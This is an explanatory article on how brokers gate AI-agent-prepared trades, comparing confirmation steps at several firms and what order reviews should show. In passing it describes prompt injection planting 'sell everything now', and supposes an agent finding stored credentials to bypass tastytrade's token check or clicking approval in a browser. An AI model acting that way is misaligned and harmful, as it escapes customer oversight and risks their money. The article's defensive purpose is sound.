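# Human confirmation before AI-prepared trades: what the order review must show and where approval fails

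## How an AI-prepared order reaches the market

An order to buy or sell a security (a share, a fund, an option) is AI-prepared if an AI system filled in its terms, whoever then sends it. The system is usually a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that the customer has linked to an account at a broker, the firm that holds the customer's money and passes orders to the market. An assistant that can use outside tools to carry out a task in several steps is called an AI agent. Many brokers can hold an agent's order until the customer approves it. Whether that approval protects anyone depends on when it happens and on what can go wrong before and after it.

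At most brokers, the customer's AI program connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released in late 2024. The broker publishes a list of tools, which are named actions such as "get a quote" or "place an order". Any AI program that supports MCP can call these tools, so the broker only has to build the connection once.

The practice reached ordinary customers in 2026. TradeStation (2026) announced its MCP connection on 13 January, at first for Claude only. Robinhood (2026) followed on 27 May with a separate account in which a customer's own agent can trade, and on 1 June Interactive Brokers (2026) announced a link that lets Claude draft orders for the client to approve. *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) credits TradeStation with the first MCP server at a US broker, but Tradier (2025) had announced one, aimed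 at developers, on 22 December 2025.

Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, reports that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors had agents in live client accounts by June, though such products hardly existed a year earlier. By 2 November, seven of the 14 brokers that Inskip tests were running their own MCP servers. These figures count launches and don't show how many customers trade this way.

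### From a sentence to order fields

*MCP Brings AI to Brokerage Accounts* (Russell, 2026) gives a sample request for TradeStation customers to type to Claude: create a limit order to buy $10,000 of Bank of America, 1 percent above last week's low. The request is a useful example because it sounds complete but leaves the AI a fair amount to work out.

At any moment a share has two prices. The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will take. A market order trades at once at the best price available, whatever that is. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, so it may never trade.

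The agent first reads account and market data. Tool names differ between brokers, but Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten. One finds a company's ticker, the short code that identifies its shares (BAC, in this case). Others return the customer's accounts, buying power, current positions and live quotes. Robinhood's quote tool returns the current price and the previous close but not last week's low, so an agent with only those ten tools would have to find the low elsewhere, perhaps on a web page. TradeStation's connection gives Claude the broker's own price data. In either case, the limit price is based on a number the customer has not seen.

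The AI then calculates the price and the number of shares. If the low was $50.00, for example, one percent above it is $50.50, and $10,000 buys 198 whole shares at that price, for $9,999. The customer typed neither 198 nor $50.50, so whoever approves the order is also approving the AI's figures.

A language model converts a plain-language instruction into an order by filling in a fixed set of fields. *Can Large Language Models Effectively Process and Execute Financial Trading Instructions?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses five: order type (market or limit), ticker, buy or sell, price, and quantity. For example, a remark about picking up 200 shares of the Chinese distiller Kweichow Moutai if the price falls to 1,800 becomes "limit, 600519, buy, 1,800, 200".

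Some requests don't fit the fields of a standard order. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) tests a request to buy 100 Microsoft shares once the price rises above $599 and stays there for at least three minutes. Gemini and Copilot both found the right ticker and made a decent attempt at the condition. But an ordinary limit order has no field for the three-minute requirement, so software has to track the price and the time and send the order later. The parts of the request that this software handles don't appear in the order.

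### From the tool call to the fill

Once the order fields are filled in, the agent calls the broker's order tool. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in a simulated environment, includes a log in which an agent sells one PayPal share using a call containing only the ticker, side and quantity. The simulated broker rejects the call and asks for the trading password. The user enters it, the agent repeats the call, and the reply shows one share sold for a fee of 14 cents. The call doesn't record what the user originally asked for, so a broker that receives only the call can't compare the order with the user's request.

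A dry run may come before the call that places an order. In a dry run, the broker checks and prices the order without sending it to the market. Robinhood's dry run simulates the order and returns pre-trade warnings.

A live order must pass the broker's automatic checks. NinjaTrader's *Safety & Disclosures*, written for an MCP server that so far trades only simulated money, lists checks on margin (the money or collateral behind a position), permissions and position limits, all of which also apply to orders typed by hand. TradeStation likewise applies the account's existing permissions and risk controls to whatever an agent does. Such checks can establish that the account may place the order, but not that the customer wants it. If the agent makes a digit error and orders 1,980 Bank of America shares, a customer with $100,000 in cash can still pay for them, so a check on funds alone won't catch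 the mistake.

The broker may add a confirmation gate, a step that holds the order until a person releases it, somewhere along this route. Brokers put the gate in different places, and some leave it off unless the customer switches it on.

Once the order reaches the market, it fills if sellers are asking $50.50 or less, and the shares and money change hands. If the ask is $51.20, the order waits. Traders call this a working order, and the customer or the agent can cancel it while it waits. Robinhood's cancel tool therefore works only on open orders. An order can also fill in part. If 120 of the 198 shares have traded, cancelling stops only the other 78.

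Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* warns that revoking an AI's access does not automatically cancel orders that are pending or partly filled. A customer who sees something odd and revokes access may still have live orders in the market, and has to cancel them separately.

A customer cannot take back a fill. Inskip reports that Public, another broker with an agent product, tells customers in its disclosure that executed transactions cannot be reversed. The customer can only make the opposite trade at a new price. Someone who buys 198 shares at an ask of $50.50 and sells them a second later at a bid of $50.48 loses $3.96, even though the market has not changed. The gap between bid and ask is small for shares of a big, heavily traded bank, but it can be a large part of the price of a thinly traded option. In any security, the price may also have moved by the time somebody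 notices the mistake. So any check meant to prevent a wrong trade has to happen before the fill.

### Where unintended trades come from

TradeStation's launch announcement warns in a footnote that AI platforms may take actions users do not intend, and Interactive Brokers tells customers that AI may submit unintended orders. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, raised the same concern in its 2026 report on supervision. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* summarizes that concern as the risk that an agent might go beyond what the user intended. None of these warnings includes an estimate of how often this happens. They also group together very different failures, which can occur in the customer's own sentence, in the AI's handling of it, or between the finished draft and the market.

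The most common cause is an ambiguous request, which can fit several orders before anyone has made a mistake. "Last week's low" might mean the lowest price at which anyone traded or the lowest daily close, and on a Sunday people may disagree about which week "last week" refers to. Kang and colleagues give a more obvious example, in which a customer wants 100 shares of "a technology stock".

An agent that lacks information about an order should ask the user for it, but models differ a lot in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with information missing, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. These weren't trading tasks, and all three models have successors, so the results are weak evidence of how today's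 agents handle orders, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent will ask.

An agent can ask about an incomplete order and still miss the details it needs. Kang and colleagues tested five models in 2024 and found that they always asked a question when a trading request was incomplete. But the models failed to ask about needed details in 15% to 43% of cases, and they asked for unnecessary details in more than three quarters. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern still matters. An agent that doesn't ask about a gap may fill it with a guess, and a guessed limit price looks exactly like one the customer chose.

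In a misreading, the request is clear but the AI gets it wrong. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use MCP tools, has a category for errors in which the agent picks the right tool and format but enters wrong values, such as a wrong date, a swapped identity or a figure with no basis in the conversation. An order with such an error is still valid. Kang and colleagues include an example by accident. The user wants to sell 200 Tencent shares at $500 each, and the model's output gives the right price but lists the order type as "market order". The paper treats the case as an example of needless questioning and doesn't mention the wrong order type. A market order would sell the shares at whatever price buyers were bidding.

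In the best-known case, which comes from crypto, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a small tip to a stranger on X on 22 February 2026 but sent everything it held, about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own count. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier and funded it with $50,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* describes the error as a misread plain-language instruction and adds that the builder had told the bot to "make no mistakes". No broker was involved, so the case isn't evidence about brokerage accounts, but it does show that one wrong quantity in a transfer is enough to cause a large loss.

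Wrong data can also cause errors, and these are harder to spot. NinjaTrader warns that agents may size orders wrongly or act on a stale quote. If the AI took last week's low from an outdated page, the limit price will still look reasonable, and the customer would have to look up the low to notice the mistake. Errors can also be hard to spot in software that an AI writes to trade a strategy over weeks. *MintEval* (2026), a benchmark for such code, describes cases where the program runs and a test on past prices produces a believable profit curve, even though a protective stop that should move with the price never does.

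Finally, the market can receive something other than what the customer approved, even when the request was clear and the AI drafted the order correctly. An agent might preview an order for one share and then submit one for a thousand. According to Inskip, the broker tastytrade guards against this by tying each order to a dry run of that exact order. An agent might also send the same order twice because the connection dropped before the broker's reply arrived. If nothing marks the second order as a repeat, the broker has two valid orders and the customer ends up with 396 shares, twice the number approved. The customer could not have prevented this by rereading the first order.

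It can take some investigation to tell afterward which of these happened. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. That should expose a misreading, but it helps less when the request was ambiguous, because both sides can cite the same sentence. Robinhood's terms put the risk of agent-placed orders on the customer either way.

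### Trades that were intended and lost money

A trade that the customer wanted but that lost money is a separate matter. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) follows Jake Nesler, a software engineer who spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he thinks about trading, then let it trade in a simulated account with $100,000. The agent ended its first week with one good call and a string of losses on speculative trades. Nesler had repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades because it kept choosing large, dull companies when left alone, so it was trading the way he had asked it to. It later returned about 7% over 30 days, against roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies, but that has no bearing on whether the early trades were intended.

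Losses like these are common. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a research survey, cites one live evaluation in which most language models lost money and another test in which most agents struggled to beat buying and holding. At the confirmation step, customers check only that the order is the one they meant to place, so they can confirm it correctly and still lose money.

The distinction does not help anyone get their money back. Finder points out that the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects US customers when a broker fails and their assets go missing, does not cover losses from a fall in a share's price or from a trade the customer never meant to make.

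In one borderline case, Inskip told Claude that she expected USO, an oil fund then trading at $127.66, to reach $140 within two weeks. She asked it to pick an expiry date and draft a bull call spread, a pair of options that gains, up to a cap, if the price rises. Claude compared 14 August with 21 August, found the two spreads almost equal in price ($2.77 and $2.79), and chose the later date. It gave one sound reason, which was that far more contracts were outstanding in the option being bought, making that option easier to trade. Its other reason, that she would get an extra week for the same money, was backwards. Inskip estimated that if USO hit $140 on 13 August, the later spread would be worth about $6.30 and the earlier one about $8.30.

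The draft order in her account still matched her request, because she had left the date to Claude. The mistake was in the chat, so a customer who checked the draft field by field would have found the expiry correctly stated as 21 August.

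## What makes a step a human confirmation gate

Brokers use the word "confirmation" for quite different things, including a code that one program hands to another. A step counts as a human confirmation gate only if three conditions hold:

1. The order cannot reach the market without the step.
2. Only a person can complete the step.
3. Refusing leaves no order behind.

The standard connection at Interactive Brokers meets all three. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* explains that the AI can prepare trade instructions, but the customer reviews and submits every order. When Inskip had Claude draft her USO options trade, the draft appeared in her trading software under its own tab, separate from her working orders, with two buttons labelled "Reject" and "Review and Submit". The second button opens the draft as an ordinary order ticket, which the customer can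 edit before sending. If she had done nothing, the draft would have expired after seven days and no order would have been sent, the same result as rejecting it.

Base, a crypto network, uses a similar design. Its MCP connection lets an agent prepare transfers and swaps. In *Approval Mode*, each of these requests returns a link and a request number. The user opens the link and approves the transaction in their own account. The agent can only check whether the user has approved it.

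A product can appear to have a gate and still fail one of the conditions. For example, the confirmation step may cover only one route to the market. B2Broker, which supplies trading platforms to brokers, offers two ways for an AI to trade on the same platform. According to B2Broker's *Full-access safety*, the AI chat inside the trading terminal asks the customer to confirm each trade, but an outside agent with full MCP access can place, cancel and close orders without asking. A customer used to the chat could easily expect the outside agent to ask too.

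It can also be hard to make sure that a person, not the AI, completes the step. Whether a password ensures this depends on where the customer types it. In the ComplexMCP log, the user gave the trading password to the agent, which could then reuse it for the next order. AAP's *Moomoo launches API Skills facility, a first in Australia and New Zealand*, a press release from April 2026, promises "manual password-secured authorisation" for every instruction an agent generates. That is a gate if the customer types the password where the AI can't read it.

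The gate at Interactive Brokers works against an AI that can only call the broker's MCP tools. But an AI that operates the customer's own browser can presumably click Review and Submit itself if the customer is logged in. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link "browser-based and similar agents" give them full control of the account, without any limits. The warning is worded very broadly, but it makes sense for an AI that operates the customer's browser.

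Finally, a refusal has to come before the order is sent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, for employees who tested its in-house agent before release, says that turning on trade approvals stops the agent from submitting new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received.

### Steps that resemble a gate

A dry run is the easiest step to mistake for a gate, because its result looks like an order review. But the broker sends that result to the agent, and the customer sees it only if the agent passes it on. The agent may also be free to skip the dry run. Robinhood lists simulating an order and placing one as separate tools. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart*, a guide for agents that use the broker's ordinary programming interface (API), likewise gives separate addresses for the dry run and the live order. It tells the agent to do the dry run first, but the live address does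 not require proof that the agent did so.

A notification comes too late to be a gate, because by the time the customer reads "bought 1,980 shares", the shares are in the account. Finder notes that Robinhood sends a push notification for every agent trade, and B2Broker rightly argues that its own notifications prevent a full-access agent from acting silently. Notifications are more useful against a series of bad trades, since the customer can step in after the first one. Even then, stopping the agent may take more than one action. At B2Broker, withdrawing consent prevents the agent from getting new access, but the agent keeps its existing access until that expires. The customer also has to disconnect the agent in the AI program.

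Telling an AI agent to ask first is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the agent has to remember the instruction, interpret it correctly and follow it every time. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* tells customers that they can review what the agent is about to do, then warns that an agent told to act without asking can place trades without confirmation. Whether anyone is asked therefore depends on the conversation. tastytrade's guide for agents similarly tells them to get explicit human approval before trading real money, but the order still goes through if the agent ignores that rule.

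An attacker can also override the instruction. B2Broker warns about prompt injection, where someone hides commands in a web page, email or document that the agent reads. The customer's "always ask me first" and the attacker's "sell everything now" both reach the model as text, and the model may follow the wrong one. A gate outside the model would still hold the order, but the customer would have to notice that they hadn't requested it.

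It is less clear whether the permission prompt in the AI program counts as a human confirmation gate. Programs such as Claude can stop and ask the user before the AI uses a tool. Russell writes that TradeStation customers see this prompt the first time Claude uses each tool and can grant access once or always. Inskip found that, for the Interactive Brokers connection, Claude Desktop users can set each action to be always allowed, ask each time, or be rejected.

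A prompt works as a confirmation gate if the program shows it before every order and the AI cannot answer it for the user. But a customer who picks "always" while buying one share, perhaps to get rid of an annoying pop-up, also lets through a later order for a thousand shares, which may come weeks afterward. The broker can't tell whether anyone saw a prompt, because it receives the same tool call either way.

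The same setting does much less harm if the broker has its own gate later in the process. At Interactive Brokers, a customer who always allows Claude to create instructions will get more drafts in the AI Instructions tab, but still has to submit each one.

### The tastytrade token

The hard case is the confirmation token at tastytrade, a US broker that specializes in options and futures. The broker's software blocks orders that skip a step called a confirmation, but no person has to take part in that step.

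tastytrade's *MCP Server* describes a connection that gives an agent 84 tools. The five that submit or change orders don't work without a token, a single-use code that the agent can get only from a dry run. Suppose the agent is preparing to buy 198 shares of Bank of America at $50.50. It calls the dry-run tool with those terms, and the server checks the order and issues a token tied to a hash of the terms. A hash is a short string calculated from data, in this case the order terms. The same terms always produce the same hash, and changing even one digit produces a different one.

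The agent then calls the order tool with the terms and the token. If the agent has changed 198 to 1,980, the hash no longer matches and the server refuses the order. The server also refuses if the token is more than 60 seconds old or the agent has already used it. The hash also covers the destination, so the agent can't check an order at one address and submit it to another.

The token shows that the order was not altered after the dry run, but not that a person agreed to the trade, because the agent both collects and submits the token. An agent can do the dry run, take the token and place the order within seconds while its user is asleep. Inskip reports that tastytrade states in its documentation that the token is not human approval.

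The token therefore meets two of the conditions, because the order tools don't work without it and an unused token expires without leaving an order behind. It fails the condition that matters most here, because software can complete the step without a person.

The agent may not even have to go through the token, although tastytrade says the server enforces the check and the agent cannot skip it. Customers run this server on their own computers, and the setup instructions have them put their account credentials in the AI program's configuration file. The ordinary API accepts orders without a token, so an agent that can read files and run commands, as coding agents can, might find the credentials and send an order through that API. It might do this without bad intentions, just to get around an error message.

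The 60-second limit creates another problem if a person is involved. Suppose the agent shows the customer the dry run and the customer takes two minutes to read it before saying yes. The token has expired by then, so the agent has to do a second dry run, and the new token is tied to whatever the agent enters this time. If it enters 1,980 shares, the check passes, even though the customer approved only the first dry run and nothing links the second token to that approval.

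Two of tastytrade's tools cancel orders. Neither needs a token, so both act the first time the agent calls them. Inskip points out that removing a protective stop, an order to sell if the price falls to a set level, immediately changes the customer's risk. A gate that covers only new orders would let the agent remove the stop without confirmation.

tastytrade's disclosures for the server allow for anything from an assistant whose orders the customer confirms one by one to an automated system that the customer builds and runs, and they make the customer responsible for unattended trading. This fits the way the token works. But in its launch announcement for the same server, tastytrade promises that "the account owner must confirm every trade". The announcement might describe how the company expects people to use the product, or it might be wrong.

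One way to fix this is to require a token that the agent can't get for itself. *CIBA for AI agents*, from the login and access software company WSO2, gives the example of a stock-trading agent. The agent asks for permission to trade, and the customer, Alice, receives the trade details on her phone. She must approve the trade before the agent receives a token that lets it act for her. The token is evidence that Alice agreed, and a hash like tastytrade's would add evidence of exactly what she agreed to.

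*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a general protocol in which a person confirms an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it, with a signed object supporting the exchange. The protocol is meant to guarantee that an AI's hallucinations (things it makes up) cannot lead to actions the person did not want. This seems too optimistic. If the AI makes up a believable limit price and the customer doesn't notice, the customer will confirm it even though the protocol is working as designed.

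### Who enforces approval at each broker

At Webull, whether a person must confirm a trade depends on which connection the customer uses. Webull's own hosted server gives the agent seven tools for preparing trades in stocks, options, futures, crypto and other assets. Each tool creates an instruction that the customer has to confirm in the Webull app or desktop program. The agent can also look up and revoke instructions, but none of the listed tools confirms one. Inskip dates this arrangement to 29 September 2026, so older descriptions of Webull may be out of date.

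Webull's local server, which customers run on their own machines, has no such step. For accounts with two-factor authentication, Webull's Singapore instructions describe a single approval in the app, which is for the connection and not for any particular order. The server then saves a token that lasts 15 days and renews with use. After that, the customer can type a request to sell 50 Tesla shares at the market price, and the agent can place the order. If the token renews as described, a customer whose agent is active every week might never have to approve the connection again.

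TradeStation states on its page for institutions that AI cannot trade without approval, and its retail page for the same connection also promises explicit confirmation before an order. Inskip treats this confirmation as enforced. But neither page explains where the customer confirms or what would stop an unconfirmed order, so the claim is hard to check. The setup guides don't explain this either. Russell mentions only the prompt in Claude, which customers can set to "always", and TradeStation's *Using MCP to Link a Brokerage Account to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the AI can place orders but doesn't describe a confirmation step.

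TradeStation has a human confirmation gate if it holds each order on its own servers until the customer releases it. It probably doesn't have one if the confirmation is a prompt in Claude or a "yes" typed into the chat. A customer could test this by setting the order tool to "always", telling the AI not to ask questions, and requesting one share at a limit price far below the market. If the order shows up as working without anyone asking the customer anything, there is no gate. The customer can then cancel the order, which is very unlikely to have filled.

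When Robinhood's trade approvals setting is on, the agent proposes a trade and the customer places it in the Robinhood app. The default depends on the type of agent. Inskip found that approvals are on by default only for Robinhood's own in-app agents. For outside agents connected through MCP, the setting was off by default in early November and had not yet reached every customer. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* covers both types of agent and advertises approvals as "turned on by default", so a reader would reasonably assume that the default applies to both.

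A setting like this is a gate while it's on, as long as the agent can't turn it off. But customers can forget whether they left it on. The agreement for Robinhood's employee testers made them responsible for whether the setting was on and for every trade placed while it was off.

Moomoo also leaves the choice to the customer. Inskip describes a toggle on Moomoo's hosted server between automatic execution and approval before execution, but doesn't give the default. The separate "skills" connection starts with simulated money and prompts for the trading password before a live order. The Australian press release promises a password for every instruction, but it covers only the skills connection, so it isn't evidence of how the hosted server works for US customers.

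Public has no gate for individual orders in either of its products. Its MCP server lets an agent place orders directly, as Inskip found, and can also price an order beforehand. In its other product, Agentic Brokerage, the customer is asked to confirm and activate an agent, which then trades without further confirmation.

The table combines the brokers' own documents with Inskip's findings on moomoo, on Public's MCP server and on the defaults for Robinhood's outside agents.

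| Broker and connection | Who enforces approval of each order | Where the customer gives it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | The broker | AI Instructions tab in the broker's platforms | Customer submits every order |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Nobody | No approval of single orders | Off until the customer qualifies and activates it |
| Webull, hosted server | The broker | Webull app or desktop program | Customer confirms every order |
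| Webull, local server | Nobody at the broker | At most, a prompt in the AI program | Agent can place orders once connected to a live account |
| TradeStation | The broker, by its own account | Not specified | Confirmation of every order, by its own account |
| Robinhood, own agents | The broker, while approvals are on | Robinhood app | On |
| Robinhood, outside agents | The broker, if the customer has the setting and turns it on | Robinhood app | Off |
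| Moomoo, hosted server | The customer chooses | Not specified | Not specified |
| Public, MCP server | Nobody at the broker | At most, a prompt in the AI program | Agent can place orders |
| Public, Agentic Brokerage | Nobody | No approval of single orders | Agent trades alone once activated |
| tastytrade | Nobody; the token checks only the terms | At most, a prompt in the AI program | Agent can complete the token step alone |

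These arrangements change quickly. All seven brokers that Inskip covers changed something between her first edition on 31 July and her 2 November edition.

### Approving a strategy instead of a trade

With Public's Agentic Brokerage, the customer gives standing permission by approving a strategy once, and the agent then trades without asking about each order. The customer therefore reviews trades after they are completed rather than before, and Public makes the customer responsible for doing so promptly and for acting at once to limit any losses.

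Approving a strategy also differs from approving a trade because the customer reviews a rule instead of specific terms, such as 198 shares of Bank of America at no more than $50.50. The orders don't exist yet, and how much the customer can know about them in advance depends on the rule.

Some rules are quite predictable. One of Interactive Brokers' sample requests for autonomous trading is to close any stock position that falls 15% below its cost basis, roughly what the customer paid for it. For shares bought at $60, the trigger is $51, and a customer can work that out for every holding before agreeing. The sale price may be lower if the market is falling fast, but the customer shouldn't be surprised by which shares the agent sells.

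In a less predictable example from Robinhood, the agent buys $100 of a stock every time its price drops 2% or more in one day. Each order is small and clear, but the rule doesn't limit the number of orders, so the customer would spend $800 in a month with eight such days. It's also unclear whether the agent should measure the drop from yesterday's close or today's high. If the AI misreads the rule, it can make a wrong trade every time the rule runs, rather than only once, as with a misread request for a single trade.

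In another of Robinhood's examples, the customer asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The customer hasn't specified the companies, amounts or prices. If the agent places the orders without showing them first, the customer has approved little more than the AI's judgment.

One approval can also cover many trades. The employee version of Robinhood's agreement describes automations that run as often as every minute and may place one or more trades each time. At that rate, an automation would run about 390 times in a regular US trading day of six and a half hours. According to the agreement, the customer may not see the quotes and disclosures that normally appear when someone places a trade by hand. These terms were for a test version in July 2026, and the terms for customers may differ.

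There are still good reasons to want a standing permission. An order to sell after a 15% fall is not much use if it waits for the customer to wake up, and ordinary stop orders have always worked without a second approval. But a stop order has fixed terms that the customer chose. Letting an agent choose the terms and trade without a second approval is a much bigger step, and the original approval is weak evidence that the customer would have agreed to any particular trade.

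### What ten approvals prove

Interactive Brokers is unusual in requiring customers to qualify before it removes the human confirmation gate. Autonomous Trading, which it launched on 21 October 2026, lets an AI place orders in a separate, cash-funded part of the account without the customer approving each one.

Descriptions of the qualification differ because the rule changed. On 28 October, Interactive Brokers required at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks in Review & Approve mode, in which the customer approves and submits each AI-drafted order. It said a test would soon be available as an alternative. Inskip's review of 2 November gives the same ten-trade rule. By 4 December, Interactive Brokers had introduced the test on its Irish site, which also covers clients of the US company, so customers can now qualify by either completing a 12-question knowledge check or making at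 least ten trades over two weeks in Review & Approve mode. The newer page does not mention a $100 minimum.

Ten approvals show that the customer has found the review screen, used it repeatedly and seen what sort of orders the agent writes. Inskip calls the requirement a built-in trial run, which seems fair. It should also expose a very unreliable agent, since one that gets half its orders wrong has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten right in a row.

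Smaller error rates can easily go unnoticed. An agent that gets one order in ten wrong still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9¹⁰). At one error in fifty, the chance is 82%. These error rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each order is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. But the figures show that a customer can't judge from ten good trades whether an agent is reliable enough to leave alone for a year.

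The approvals are even weaker evidence that the customer was paying attention. If an agent makes one mistake in fifty orders, a customer who clicks Review and Submit without reading anything will usually finish with ten correct trades, just like a customer who checked every field. Spotting and rejecting three bad drafts is much better evidence of careful reading, but only executed trades count towards the ten, so a customer who approves everything qualifies sooner.

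The trial may not resemble what comes afterwards, either. A customer could approve ten simple purchases of a large index fund and then have the agent sell options every Monday, which is another of Interactive Brokers' sample requests. Even a customer who tested that strategy would see it run only twice in two weeks. The published requirement doesn't mention using the same AI throughout, so a customer could apparently qualify with one program and then connect a different one.

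The knowledge check can show that a customer knows, for example, that revoking the AI's access does not cancel pending orders, a fact that might never come up in ten trouble-free trades. But it does not include a trial of the agent, so a customer who qualifies this way may never have reviewed an AI-drafted order before the agent starts placing orders itself.

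## Instrument, direction, quantity and account

A confirmation gate lets the customer stop an order, but the customer can only object to what the order review shows. Four fields describe the trade: the instrument (the security being traded), the direction (buy or sell), the quantity and the account. A short summary can seem correct even if it omits all four.

Suppose a customer owns 40 Class A shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in a taxable account and 24 Class C shares in a retirement account. Class A shares (ticker GOOGL) carry one vote each, while Class C shares (ticker GOOG) carry none. Thinking only of the taxable account, the customer asks an AI agent to "sell half my Alphabet" and expects to sell 20 GOOGL. The agent looks at the retirement account instead and drafts a sale of 12 GOOG.

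If the order review contains only the words "Sell half your Alphabet position", the customer will probably approve it. The summary fits both orders, since 12 is half of 24 and 20 is half of 40. It also repeats the customer's own words, which makes it look as if the agent understood. With the four fields written out, and an assumed price of $300 for either class, the orders look quite different:

| Field | Order the customer meant | Order the AI drafted |
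|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Alphabet Inc. Class A (GOOGL), Nasdaq, US dollars | Alphabet Inc. Class C (GOOG), Nasdaq, US dollars |
| Direction | Sell, reducing a holding | Sell, reducing a holding |
| Quantity | 20 shares, about $6,000; holding falls from 40 to 20 | 12 shares, about $3,600; holding falls from 24 to 12 |
| Account | Taxable | Retirement |

Only the direction is the same. The starting position may be the easiest difference to spot, because a customer who remembers owning 40 shares will see that 24 is wrong. Showing only "12 shares" helps less if the customer never worked out that half meant 20. A third reading, half of all 64 shares, would take two orders.

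Interactive Brokers suggests a prompt that customers can use to see the account, side (direction), quantity, order type, limit price, estimated value and available cash before the AI creates an instruction. The list leaves out the instrument. In the Alphabet example, the customer could still catch the mistake from the account and quantity. But if the customer held 40 shares of each class in one account, a sale of 20 GOOG would look almost exactly like a sale of 20 GOOGL. Most AI programs would probably include the ticker anyway, but customers can easily add "full name, ticker and share class" to the prompt.

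### Instrument

For a share, the order review should show the company's full name, the ticker, the share class, the exchange and the currency, because a ticker or a name alone can match the wrong company.

CBS News' *Confused Investors Keep Buying FORD, Thinking It's Ford* (2019) describes investors who mistook another company's ticker for Ford Motor's. Ford Motor trades under F. FORD belonged to Forward Industries, a company then worth about $10 million that made carrying cases for medical devices. A customer who asks for Ford and sees "Buy 100 FORD" has no reason to suspect a mistake. Company names can also be ambiguous, since "Apple" could mean the iPhone maker or Apple Hospitality, which owns hotels.

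Investors may buy the wrong company when two tickers look alike. In *Massively Confused Investors Making Conspicuously Ignorant Choices (MCI–MCIC)*, Rashes (2001) studied shares with similar tickers. MCI Communications, a telephone company, traded as MCIC, while MCI was the ticker of MassMutual Corporate Investors, an investment fund. For one such pair, Rashes found that returns, trading volume and volatility moved together over short periods. Most of the price distortions disappeared within several days, as one would expect if some buyers had picked the wrong ticker.

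Balashov and Nikiforov (2019), in *How Much Do Investors Trade Because of Name/Ticker Confusion?*, looked for the same pattern across the US market. According to Li (2023), in *Does Short-term Non-fundamental Mispricing Affect the Economy?*, they chose pairs from 1993 to 2013 by looking for tickers that appeared in another company's name, differed by an extra letter or two, or had the last two letters switched. They added pairs from news reports, such as Graco and Newell Brands, which owns a brand called Graco. This produced 254 pairs that investors seemed most likely to confuse.

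Balashov and Nikiforov then compared turnover, the fraction of a company's shares that changes hands, within each pair. In 12% to 25% of the pairs, turnover moved together in a way they attributed to confusion. They estimated that mistaken trades made up 5% of turnover, and Li specifies that this means turnover in the companies people bought by mistake. When one company's price moved sharply, its look-alike had an abnormal return of about 0.5% over three hours. The bank F&M Trust (2019) quotes the paper's estimate of 8.2 million shares traded by mistake and $1.1 million in transaction costs per pair per year.

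The best evidence for confusion is that the companies' turnover stopped moving together once the cause of the confusion disappeared. But the researchers inferred the mistakes from market data and did not observe anyone choosing the wrong company. Nikiforov told CNN, in a story carried by CBS News, that algorithms also trade on unexplained price moves, so some of the extra trading probably came from software following other traders. The effect may also depend on the market. Davies, Hillier and Thamm found only limited evidence of it among UK shares in *Investor confusion and similarly identified securities* (2007).

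A more recent US working paper, *When Markets Get Confused* (Bäckman, Balakina and colleagues, 2025), did find that news about one company can move the price of another with a similar ticker. It examined 998 news events from 2001 to 2021 involving companies whose tickers were one small typing error apart. The study paired only companies in different industries, to rule out shared news, and compared each look-alike with a company of similar size in the look-alike's own industry but with a dissimilar ticker. The look-alikes' prices moved much more after the news than those of the comparison companies. The cost of trading the look-alikes also rose, peaking about 49% higher five minutes after the news and returning to normal within half an hour. Someone who reacts to news by buying the wrong ticker may therefore also pay more to trade.

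In March 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in Zoom Technologies (ZOOM) because of concerns that investors were confusing it with the unrelated Zoom Video Communications (ZM), which had become widely known during lockdowns. Fortune (2020) reported that the smaller company's shares had risen more than 240% in about a month.

None of these studies tested AI agents, and an agent that searches for "Ford Motor" with a broker's lookup tool may well find the right ticker more often than a person typing from memory. The studies are more useful as evidence about the person who approves the order. Nikiforov told CNN that most investors take a week or more to reverse a mistaken purchase, and Li found that the look-alike's price took about ten days to recover fully. If those buyers were confused, they held the wrong stock for days without noticing, so a customer who glances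 at a ticker for a few seconds could easily miss the same mistake.

Nikiforov suggests that brokers warn customers about look-alikes. An order review could show "Forward Industries, Inc. (FORD). This is not Ford Motor Company (F)." He and Balashov found that more than 55% of listed companies share a meaningful part of a name or ticker with another company. If brokers warned about all of them, customers would see the warning so often that they would learn to ignore it. A list closer to the 254 high-risk pairs makes more sense.

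The exchange and currency matter when a company trades in several places. Shell uses the ticker SHEL in both London and New York, but each New York security represents two ordinary shares. "Buy 100 SHEL" can therefore mean 100 ordinary shares or the equivalent of 200. London also quotes the price in pence, so a customer who reads 2,700 as pounds will be wrong by a factor of 100.

Options need more detail because one stock can have hundreds of them. The review should give the expiry date, the strike price (the price at which the holder can buy or sell the underlying shares), and whether the option is a call (a right to buy) or a put (a right to sell). It should also give the multiplier, the number of shares one contract covers. This is normally 100 for US stock options, but their prices are quoted per share, so the USO spread that Inskip priced at $2.79 would cost $279.

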